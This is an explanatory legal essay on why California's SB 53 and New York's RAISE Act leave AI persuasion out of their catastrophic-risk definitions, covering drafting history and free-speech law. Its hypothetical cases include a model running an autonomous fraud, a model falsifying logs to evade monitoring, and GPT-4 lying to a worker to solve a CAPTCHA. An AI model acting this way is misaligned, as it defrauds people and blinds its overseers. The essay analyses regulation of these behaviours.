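# Free speech and the absence of persuasion from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

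## What the two laws count as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the dangers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Both laws require the companies that build these models to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", and to report certain accidents to the state. Each law's definition of that phrase includes a short list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, a few serious crimes that a model commits with no human in charge, and escape from human control.

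Neither "persuasion" nor "manipulation" appears in the definition. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Manipulation is narrower and means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

The people who handled the bill knew about this concern. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed propaganda and misinformation first among malicious uses, before cyberattacks and biological weapons. The committee's staff cited research in which chatbots persuaded better than people did. They also described an experiment in which bots posed as real users on Reddit to change minds, and warned that such practices at scale "could undermine democratic institutions". The committee heard the bill on September 11, 2025. Two days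 later the Senate accepted the final text, which has no item on propaganda, by 29 votes to 8, according to the vote record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may explain why the two laws omit persuasion. It protects speech from government interference, and persuasion is speech. A legislature that orders companies to treat persuasive speech as a potential catastrophe invites a lawsuit and accusations of censorship. How much of the omission this explains depends on what the laws count as catastrophic, which includes some of what people fear from persuasive AI.

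### Whom the laws bind and what they require

Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that the developer adds. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register with New York as large developers.

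Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. A company below the revenue threshold need only list a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, a defined set of accidents and near-accidents.

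A large developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, whether outsiders check its work, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves). The developer's transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any such assessment that concerns its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

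Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". Each large developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can sue the company for breaking it. New York's original text also barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended law dropped this ban and now relies on disclosure, as California's does. The two laws now differ mostly in timing and enforcement.

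| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
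| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a fee |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |

Both statutes apply their main civil penalties only to large frontier developers. New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

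Nearly all of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". A frontier AI framework is defined as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the assessments that a large developer must summarise are of those risks. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. If a company suspects that its new model can move voters' opinions by a wide margin, neither law obliges it to test for that or to publish what it finds, and only another law could prohibit a misleading public statement about the results.

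A company may still write about persuasion in its framework, but it is doubtful that a state could hold the company to what it wrote. The laws require a company to comply with its framework, which is a document about catastrophic risks, so a chapter on persuasion is arguably not part of it.

### The definition, part by part

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will contribute materially to a harm of a certain size. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on the law's list. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces California's text as enacted. New York's text is in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

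To meet the size requirement, the incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion, counting intangible property. Neither measure covers a lost election or a public that has come to believe something false. The size requirement matters more for persuasion than the list of conduct does, because even if a legislature added "mass manipulation" to the list, most mass manipulation would still not count.

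Neither law defines "incident". The single-incident requirement is easy to apply to the release of a pathogen or the failure of a power grid, but much harder to apply to harm that builds up through many small events, as harm from persuasion usually does.

As for conduct, the model must be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
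- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "including theft by false pretense";
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The committee's staff explained that the listed harms were selected for their novelty. A working group that Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The staff wrote that each listed item used to require expert knowledge. They added that models able to act with little prompting could "commit crimes, deceive users, or evade control" in ways that earlier technology could not. The definition includes crimes and evasion of control, but it includes deceiving users only where the deception amounts to theft.

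People commit extortion by making threats, and theft by false pretense by lying to get someone's property. So the definition does cover manipulation, provided that it ends in somebody losing property and no human is supervising the model.

The laws exclude some dangers that otherwise meet every requirement. The exclusion most relevant to persuasion covers information that a model outputs when something "substantially similar" is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. Its evident purpose is to avoid holding developers responsible for what anyone can find in a library. Political persuasion consists largely of arguments and claims already in public circulation, to which a model adds tailoring, persistence and volume. A developer could therefore argue that its model supplied nothing new. A critic could reply that the danger comes from the delivery rather than the information,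 and that a newly invented lie is not yet publicly accessible anywhere else. The text does not settle this question, which has no practical effect now but would matter if a legislature added persuasion to the list.

Lawful activity of the federal government also does not count, nor does harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

A separate section of each law excludes losses in the value of equity (company shares) from property damage. This rules out what may be the most direct route from false speech to a billion-dollar loss. If a model flooded the internet with convincing reports that a large bank had failed, and the bank's market value fell by $5 billion in an afternoon, neither law would count the shareholders' losses as property damage. The Assembly committee's staff listed the equity rule and the public-information rule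 among amendments made to address opponents' concerns, and gave no sign that anyone had market manipulation in mind.

SB 53 has a second, slightly wider definition for its whistleblower rules. It covers any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold, but lists the same conduct.

The two states' definitions of catastrophic risk match word for word, including the exclusions, apart from numbering and the way figures are written. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also treats them as the same definition. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" belongs to the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the catastrophic risk definition's item on evading control as limited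 to evasion that shows such risk. The laws differ slightly in what they require of a framework. A Californian developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, while a New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

The RAISE Act's final text adopted SB 53's wording, so the absence of persuasion from it is weak evidence that New York made a separate decision to leave it out. New York's earlier draft, however, had a similar list of catastrophic harms of its own.

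### Four cases

A large developer must consider whether harm that meets the definition is foreseeable and describe what it does about that risk. If a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, the developer must report that harm as a critical safety incident. Each case below assumes a frontier model made by a large developer.

**The investment scam.** A model, acting on its own, invents an investment fund, solicits people online and takes $1.2 billion from them. The loss exceeds the threshold, and money counts because property may be intangible and the committee's staff described the threshold as damage to "rights in money or property". The conduct would be theft by false pretense if a human did it, and because the wording makes that comparison, there is no need to decide whether a model can intend to defraud. No person supervised the model. The "single incident" requirement is the hardest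 to meet, because a developer would argue that ten thousand victims, each defrauded in a separate conversation, make ten thousand incidents. The better reading is probably that one scheme is one incident, since frauds on this scale nearly always have many victims and "theft by false pretense" would otherwise apply to almost no cases.

So the scam counts, and it is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. It would not count if a human fraudster ran the operation and used the model to write the messages, because the model would no longer be acting without human oversight, though the victims would lose just as much. It would also not count if the model talked up a worthless stock and the victims' loss was the fall in their shares, because the equity rule excludes most or all of that damage.

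**The election campaign.** A campaign uses a model to write and deliver personal messages to millions of voters, and the messages shift enough votes to change the result. Neither law would count this as catastrophic. The harm is not of the required size, since nobody has died and no property has been lost. The conduct is not covered either, because winning votes does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or any of the four listed crimes, and the campaign's staff are supervising the model. Persuasion by a model acting entirely on its own would still not be on the list, whether or not the messages were true. If the campaign's lies set off riots in which 60 people died, the harm would be large enough, but the case would most likely still not count, because incitement is not a listed crime.

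People usually have this case in mind when they ask why the laws leave out persuasion, and it falls far outside what either law counts as catastrophic. To cover it, the laws would have to add both a new kind of harm and a new kind of conduct.

If a chatbot talked 60 users into killing themselves over several months, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50, but on balance the case would not count as catastrophic. The chatbot would arguably be acting without human oversight, since no person reviews each reply. But its conduct would probably not meet the crime requirement, because persuading someone to commit suicide is usually not murder or assault, even where the law punishes the encouragement as a separate offence. A prosecutor might argue for murder if the chatbot had lied to its users or coerced them. The deaths might also not count as a single incident, because they followed from separate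 conversations with sixty people. However, anyone who accepts that a scam with thousands of victims is one incident has some reason to say the same of sixty deaths with one cause, such as a faulty update.

The laws could also cover harm from a chatbot's words as a critical safety incident, which includes "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A single death is enough. Neither law defines loss of control, so if a chatbot defies its developer's instructions on self-harm and someone dies, the company must report it only if that defiance counts as loss of control rather than a product malfunction. New York has since addressed part of this harm in a separate law on chatbots and minors, which Hochul signed in October 2026 and which restricts emotionally manipulative replies, The Paypers reports.

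If a model doing ordinary work inside the company falsifies its activity logs to hide what it is doing from the staff who monitor it, its conduct fits the definition's item on evading control. When nobody is harmed, the incident doesn't reach the level of harm that a catastrophe requires. But the definition concerns risks, so the developer still has to consider where such evasion could lead.

The reporting duty covers this case more directly. Critical safety incidents include a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the falsified logs show that increased risk, the developer has 15 days to report the incident to California and, from January 2027, 72 hours to report it to New York.

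This item covers only deception of the developer, so a model's deception of the public, however skilful, does not have to be reported under it. The committee's staff recalled a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Even outside a test, this would not have qualified, because the worker was not the developer.

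### Who could lengthen the list

SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but not of "catastrophic risk". Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must look at recent evidence each year and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature decides whether to make the changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, and the committee's staff list the removal of that power among the changes made for opponents.

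The staff expected that the department might propose criteria for coverage based on what a model can do instead of raw computing power. In principle, it could suggest covering a model because the model is unusually persuasive. The company would then have to report to the state on weapons, crimes and loss of control, but still not on persuasion. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly figures on reported incidents, but it has no duty to recommend changes. Any addition to California's list therefore has to start with a legislator or somebody lobbying one. Some lobbying over the law has already begun. In August 2026, OpenAI said the SB 53 framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

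New York's arrangement is looser. From January 1, 2028, the new office must produce an annual report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". Those recommendations aren't limited to particular definitions, so the office could propose adding manipulation to the list. Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the Act, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

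A court would very likely strike down a rule from the office that added a fourth kind of conduct to the list, because the legislature wrote the definition out in full and such a rule would change the Act. One of the two powers in the relevant section is to adopt rules that "implement" the Act. Cooley describes the office's rulemaking power as broad and notes that California's agency has nothing similar.

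The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" for information that would help safety and transparency, so long as they are consistent with the Act's underlying purpose. This sentence does not mention catastrophic risk, so on a generous reading the office could leave the definition of catastrophic risk unchanged and require large developers to publish the results of any persuasion tests they run. But the examples in the same sentence suggest a narrower reading. Information after an incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and the sending of frameworks to the office all belong to the existing scheme. The legislature's findings are also about catastrophic risks. A rule on persuasion tests would therefore be open to challenge as going beyond the Act's purpose, as well as under the First Amendment.

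### Four terms from free-speech law

The First Amendment binds state governments as well as the federal one, and four terms recur in disputes over it.

A *content-based law* applies to speech because of its subject or its message. A ban on AI-written messages about candidates is content-based because an official has to read a message to know whether the ban applies. A limit on loudspeaker volume applies equally to sermons and advertisements, so it is not content-based.

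*Viewpoint discrimination* means treating speech differently because of the side it takes, and judges regard it as the worst form of content-based regulation. An example would be a rule that restricts AI messages that weaken trust in elections but not those that strengthen it. Laws against misinformation are open to this objection because someone in government has to decide which claims are false, and people whose claims are judged false tend to see a political motive.

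*Strict scrutiny* is the hardest constitutional test, and courts normally apply it to content-based laws. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most courts would accept honest elections as a compelling interest. The state generally has more trouble with the means, because a challenger can point to something milder, such as a label on the message or a public rebuttal, and the state must show why that would not work. But states have long punished fraud and extortion, even though people commit them with words, which is one reason a legislature can put theft by false pretense on a list with little constitutional risk.

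*Compelled disclosure* is a legal duty to publish or report information. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak, so courts may treat such a duty as forced speech. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of compelled disclosure. Adding persuasion to their lists of catastrophic risks would require companies to assess the danger and write about it, but would not forbid models from persuading anyone. For some disclosures of factual, uncontroversial commercial information, courts apply *Zauderer* review, a test named after a 1985 Supreme Court case that is much more lenient than strict scrutiny.

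## How the list of risks was written, 2024 to 2026

The list of catastrophic risks began in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. That bill already listed weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by unsupervised models. Wiener reworked the list for SB 53 the next year, and New York's legislators borrowed from both of his bills. None of these versions included persuasion or manipulation, so no committee ever had to justify removing it, and the reason for the omission is hard to document. The drafters did leave a good record of what they knew, what they changed and who asked for the changes.

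### The list in SB 1047

SB 1047 went much further than SB 53. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill also prohibited the release of any such model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out the definition of that term for a hearing on June 18, 2024. It covered four kinds of harm:

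- the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones;
- the same amount of harm from a model that, acting autonomously, does what would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

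SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent of the last item in Wiener's lists, which covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. Only that item could have covered a disaster caused by persuasion that involved no listed crime. If a model's messages had set off riots that killed hundreds of people, a court could have found a grave harm to public safety as severe as a cyberattack. A manipulated election is a harder case, because "public safety and security" suggests physical danger and a judge would have had to compare the loss of a fair vote with mass casualties.

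The bill also had an early form of the exclusion for public information. At first it counted a harm only if the harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee's staff pointed out that this could excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could have used a knife instead. Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the exclusion to that. Staff still called it imperfect. They thought it would give advanced AI some of the protection that the internet gets from Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. They also noticed that the "public" information might have come from another AI model, a problem that SB 53's final wording addresses by requiring a source other than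 a foundation model. Wiener and the sponsors explained the exclusion as a rule about what a model provides beyond a library or a search engine, not as a protection for speech, though it could one day help a developer argue that political messages don't count.

The people behind SB 1047 knew that some experts feared persuasion by AI. The committee's 2024 analysis begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who listed deeper inequality, "manipulation and misinformation," and the loss of control of AI systems among the serious risks. Later in the same summary, staff praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of loss of control, the only risk they quoted there from the letter's list. Further on, they quoted a 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked whether machines should be allowed to flood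 information channels with propaganda.

One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. Hendrycks has written that in a world of persuasive AI, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they talk to most. The fund is very unlikely to have overlooked persuasion when it backed a list of risks that left it out.

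### The working group's test

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he asked for rules based on evidence. He then appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on June 17, 2025. On July 8, Wiener amended SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations.

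The working group's report influenced which dangers the bill named. In his statement for the July hearing, Wiener quoted the report on the growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" (reproduced in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill's opening findings name the same three dangers. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies wrote that these were the risks SB 53 "aims to address and gather more evidence about".

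SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain cases in which a model acted on its own, but it did not count a model's escape from control as a critical harm. By July 2025, the list in SB 53 included loss of control. Wiener was therefore willing to add a danger between one bill and the next, even one on which the evidence was thin and experts disagreed.

The working group also supplied the marginal-risk test, which is used to judge how much danger a model adds to that of older technology. The committee's July analysis quotes this test, then immediately introduces the definition of catastrophic risk with the words "To that end". Staff added that the high threshold for deaths and damage meant the bill would capture "only the most dire situations".

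The staff's argument that each listed item once took expert knowledge works for weapons and cyberattacks. Staff wrote that a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide the same person through making a new one. The argument is weak for the listed crimes, since extortion and theft never required specialist training. For those, staff argued instead that a model can act with little or no human prompting.

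Persuasion could pass the test on that second ground. The staff cited research in which chatbots out-argued people, particularly when the chatbots had personal information about them. No search engine can hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters while posing as a neighbour. On the other hand, societies have long lived with propaganda, through radio, television and social media, and AI may only make it cheaper to produce. Reasonable people could disagree about whether persuasion passes, but the staff never applied the test to it. They applied it to the items that Wiener had already put in the bill, so marginal risk explains why those items are on the list better than it explains why others were left out.

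The preference for "the most dire situations" is a stronger reason for leaving persuasion out, at least if "dire" means many deaths or an enormous financial loss. But the drafters chose that too, and a legislature could have decided that a corrupted election was dire.

### Propaganda in the committee's analyses

The privacy committee's own account of why frontier models are dangerous shows the gap more clearly than any other document in the drafting record. The July 2025 analysis lists propaganda first among the malicious uses, as does the September one, and gives it more space than cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

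Staff began with deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video of things that never happened, made or altered by software) and cited fake calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden. They then warned that users who form close bonds with flattering chatbots could become "highly susceptible to the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". Next they quoted a full paragraph from Hendrycks, who fears that people will distrust everything from outside their own circle and lose the ability to solve problems together. Staff quoted him again under systemic risks, on how powerful people might use AI to suppress dissent and spread disinformation.

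Four pages later, the same analysis explains the bill's list of risks, which includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and evasion of control. Propaganda is the only subject under malicious uses that the list omits, and staff did not comment on the omission. They kept the passage almost word for word in the September analysis, when the bill was nearly final.

The passage proves that the committee knew about the danger, but not that anyone proposed to act on it in SB 53. It is weak evidence that somebody considered persuasion and rejected it, because it comes from a general introduction to AI, which staff write to inform legislators about a technology as well as to defend a bill.

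The analyses weaken one innocent explanation for leaving out persuasion, that the evidence on it was too poor. Staff separated risks that had already done harm, such as deepfakes and privacy violations, from "less-established" ones, which included "widespread social harms caused by malicious actors or loss of human control over AI". Mass persuasion and loss of control thus fell in the same group, but only loss of control made the list. The sponsors also defended the bill as a way to gather evidence on uncertain risks, so by their reasoning, uncertainty about persuasion was a reason to make companies report on it.

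### From July to September 2025

The biggest changes to SB 53's list came in the two months before it passed. The table compares the version Wiener introduced in July with the versions immediately before and after it.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53, September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously hurt | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property; falls in share value excluded |
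| How the harm must arise | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Conducting or assisting in any cyberattack | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Serious or violent felonies by a model acting autonomously | Extortion, theft (including by deception), serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion, theft (including by false pretense), without meaningful human oversight |
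| Evading control | Not a critical harm | Included | Included |
| Other grave harms | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Public information | Excluded | No exclusion | Excluded |

Some of these changes widened the list. At the July hearing, Wiener accepted amendments that lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50 and named murder and assault. Most later changes narrowed the list, and the most important one for persuasion removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

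A scheme is a plan that a person may carry out through thousands of separate acts, and a course of conduct is a series of related acts. Influence campaigns work this way, succeeding by repetition because a single message rarely changes much. Under the July wording, the investment scam described earlier would have been one scheme, so nobody would have needed to ask whether it was one incident or ten thousand. To add mass manipulation to the July text, a legislature could have added an item to the list and relied on the existing words to combine the effects of many messages. With the final text, it would also have to rewrite the opening of the definition.

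Business groups pressed for those words to be removed. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations told the committee in a letter that the definition was contradictory because it listed both a single incident and a scheme, "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". In the letter, which the July analysis quotes at length, they also listed things the bill would ideally exclude: blackmail, theft by deception, "federation operation" (probably a slip for federal operations), publicly available data, contributions that were not material, and cyber threats.

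Opponents got much of what they wanted. The September text excludes publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity and harm the model did not materially contribute to. It no longer covers a model that merely assists a human hacker. According to the September analysis, the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns.

But blackmail and theft by deception stayed in the bill as extortion and theft by false pretense, though the September text limits them to models acting without meaningful human oversight. They are the only two forms of manipulation on the list, and this was the only recorded dispute over manipulation. The trade groups that wanted them removed argued that a developer's safety protocol works better when it is focused, and didn't say that the items burdened speech.

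The only wrongdoing through words left on the list is therefore the kind the law already punishes. A legislature worried about the First Amendment would have drawn the line there, but so would one that had never thought about it and simply picked familiar crimes that cause large losses.

The September amendments also removed a second way the bill might have covered persuasion. The July bill had a separate term, "dangerous capability", for things a model could do, whether or not it had done them. The committee's July amendments would have required developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. If persuasion had been a fifth dangerous capability, a company might have had to report an unusually persuasive model before anyone was harmed. This is a more natural way to regulate persuasion than counting casualties,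 because researchers can measure experimentally how far a model shifts people's opinions.

Opponents complained that SB 53's overlapping terms were confusing, and by September the drafters had folded dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had changed in a similar way in June 2024, when the committee rewrote its text on "hazardous capabilities" in terms of critical harms to make the language simpler. In both bills, the focus shifted from what a model can do to the damage it might cause.

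### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before Wiener put his list into SB 53. Like SB 1047, its first version used the term "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two ways. The first was someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was a model, acting with no meaningful human intervention, doing something that would be a crime under New York's Penal Law if a person did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

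New York took much of this from California. The last version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had described crimes by an unsupervised model in nearly the same terms, including intent, recklessness and gross negligence. California's committee staff wrote in the July analysis that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define the types of risks" that developers must address.

The first text of New York's RAISE Act covered more harm done through words than SB 53 does. SB 53 lists four crimes, while the New York text included most of the serious offences in the state's Penal Law. That law treats intentionally causing or aiding a suicide as manslaughter, and it makes inciting a riot a crime. A chatbot that knowingly talked a hundred people into suicide, or a model that on its own urged a crowd into a deadly riot, might have met the conduct requirement. But a prosecutor would also have had to show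 that the machine had intent or something like it, which is a serious obstacle. Neither state's text covered persuading voters, even with dishonest messages.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that the legislature later change it, and the resulting chapter amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed all of this. New York replaced its definition with California's, which lowered the number of victims from 100 to 50 and cut the range of crimes to four. Law firms described the change as an effort to align the two states, and Cooley called it a "California makeover". Companies that must comply in both states have an obvious interest in a single definition. The shorter list of crimes came with the rest of California's text, and none of the firms linked it to speech.

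New York's earlier draft drew on SB 1047, as SB 53 did, so it is no better evidence than the final text that New York made a separate decision about persuasion. Wiener and his sponsors originally left persuasion out in 2024, and later drafters kept the omission.

### Free speech in the drafting record

Staff did not mention the First Amendment, free speech or censorship in the committee's two analyses of SB 53, and neither did opponents in the letters that staff reproduced. One might expect some mention if fear of the First Amendment had shaped the list. When the committee's staff discussed SB 1047's definitions the year before, the closest they came was their remark about Section 230. Newsom gave size, context and evidence as his grounds for vetoing SB 1047.

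The closest thing to a speech argument came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed SB 53. It complained about the bill's "forced transparency", a phrase that a lawyer could easily turn into an objection to compelled speech. But in the part of its letter that the committee quoted, the association worried that competitors would learn business secrets and attackers would learn where models were weak. It also called the definition of catastrophic risk vague, arguing that developers might be held liable for what a model could do rather than what it had done.

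The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which joined the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, knew how to make a First Amendment argument because it had recently fought Florida's and Texas's social media laws on those grounds up to the US Supreme Court. The committee printed the coalition's September letter with cuts, and the missing parts might mention speech. The July letter, which is much longer, covers the bill's scope, its definitions, whistleblowers, trade secrets and penalties. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which often object when a state regulates speech, are not on the lists of registered supporters and opponents.

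The opponents' silence shows very little, because nobody protests against a provision that a bill doesn't contain, and companies facing a list of weapons and crimes had no reason to defend the right to persuade. The drafters' silence is slightly stronger evidence against the free-speech explanation. Staff explained the list at length, with reasons for its items, and if a constitutional limit had been the accepted reason for stopping there, saying so would have been easy and politically useful. But committee staff rarely explain what a bill leaves out, advice to a senator from the legislature's own lawyers is normally confidential, and a sponsor who decides not to raise a troublesome subject leaves no record of the decision. The drafting record gives the free-speech explanation no direct support but doesn't rule it out.

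### The dates of the drafts and of the rulings

Court rulings against California's speech laws may help explain the absence of persuasion, since several came while Wiener was working on these bills, but the order of events limits how much they can explain.

| Date | Drafting | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2024 | Committee hears SB 1047, with its list of critical harms | |
| September 4, 2024 | | Federal appeals court rules for the company X against a California law on reporting by social media companies |
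| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| October 2, 2024 | | Federal judge blocks a California law on election deepfakes |
| June 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act | |
| July 8, 2025 | Wiener puts the list into SB 53 | |
| August 2025 | | The same judge rules against two California laws on election deepfakes |
| September 5, 2025 | SB 53's list reaches its final form | |
| March 27, 2026 | New York adopts SB 53's definition | |

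SB 1047's list was published more than two months before the first of these rulings, and Newsom did not sign the election deepfake laws at issue until September 17, 2024. Wiener and his sponsors therefore cannot have left persuasion out in reaction to the rulings.

The deepfake rulings came too late to have caused the omission of persuasion, but drafters may already have been cautious for First Amendment reasons. Courts had applied strict scrutiny to content-based laws for decades, and any competent drafter in early 2024 would have known that a law about persuading the public invited a challenge. The rulings later confirmed that concern.

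The rulings of August 2025 are unlikely to have prompted the September amendments, although the amendments removed "scheme, or course of conduct" only days later. In their letter, the trade groups had already criticized the phrase as too broad in time for the hearing on July 16, before either ruling.

The September 2024 decision in favour of X is a more plausible reason that persuasion was left off the list. The law in that case required social media companies to report to the state on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 also requires companies to report. Adding persuasion to it in 2025 would have created a duty to report on a contested kind of speech, less than a year after the appeals court with authority over California had ruled against one. No document in the committee's record shows that anyone proposed this.

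## When a state restricts persuasive speech

Neither California nor New York has restricted AI persuasion itself. If a state did, for example by forbidding developers to release a frontier model that manipulates people into changing their votes, a developer or user would sue. The court would have to decide whether a model's output is speech under the First Amendment and, if so, whose speech it is. It would then ask whether the law is content-based, which normally leads to strict scrutiny, and whether the forbidden messages belong to one of the few kinds of speech, such as fraud, that states may punish anyway. Judges have decades of precedent on the last two questions, but not on whether a model's output is speech or whose it is.

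### Whose speech a model's output might be

Both sides of this debate mostly accept that today's models have no constitutional rights. A challenger therefore has to name a person or a company whose rights the law infringes.

The developer is one possible speaker. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher, because the company picks the training data and adjusts the model's answers with human feedback, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets an editorial line. They admit this claim is shaky, since nobody at the company has written or even seen most of what the model produces.

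They put more weight on the user's rights as a listener. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information and ideas, and has used it to protect advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda. They note that readers have a protected interest in Aristotle's work, even though courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights. They imagine a state law against AI output that discusses abortion or climate change, and object that it would keep users from arguments "they might find persuasive". On this view, the power to persuade is a reason to protect the output. Users are also speakers, because they edit and publish what a model drafts for them, and the First Amendment covers the tools of speech, such as cameras and printing presses.

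Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rejects most of this in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's answer is not the message of anyone who holds speech rights. Developers build these systems to say essentially anything, including things the developers have never considered and would disagree with, so a developer is no more the speaker than a parent is when a child talks. The user isn't the speaker either, because she asked for something she did not already have. The company also can't claim the output as corporate speech, since a corporation's speech rights come from those of the people in it.

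The two accounts disagree about how strong a right to listen is when the speaker has no rights. Salib relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out under a law against advocates of communism. If he had had First Amendment rights as a speaker, the law would probably have counted as viewpoint discrimination, but the Court upheld the exclusion because the government had a legitimate reason for it. Salib reads *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), where journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners, as equally lenient, and concludes that a state could regulate AI output for any genuine and legitimate reason.

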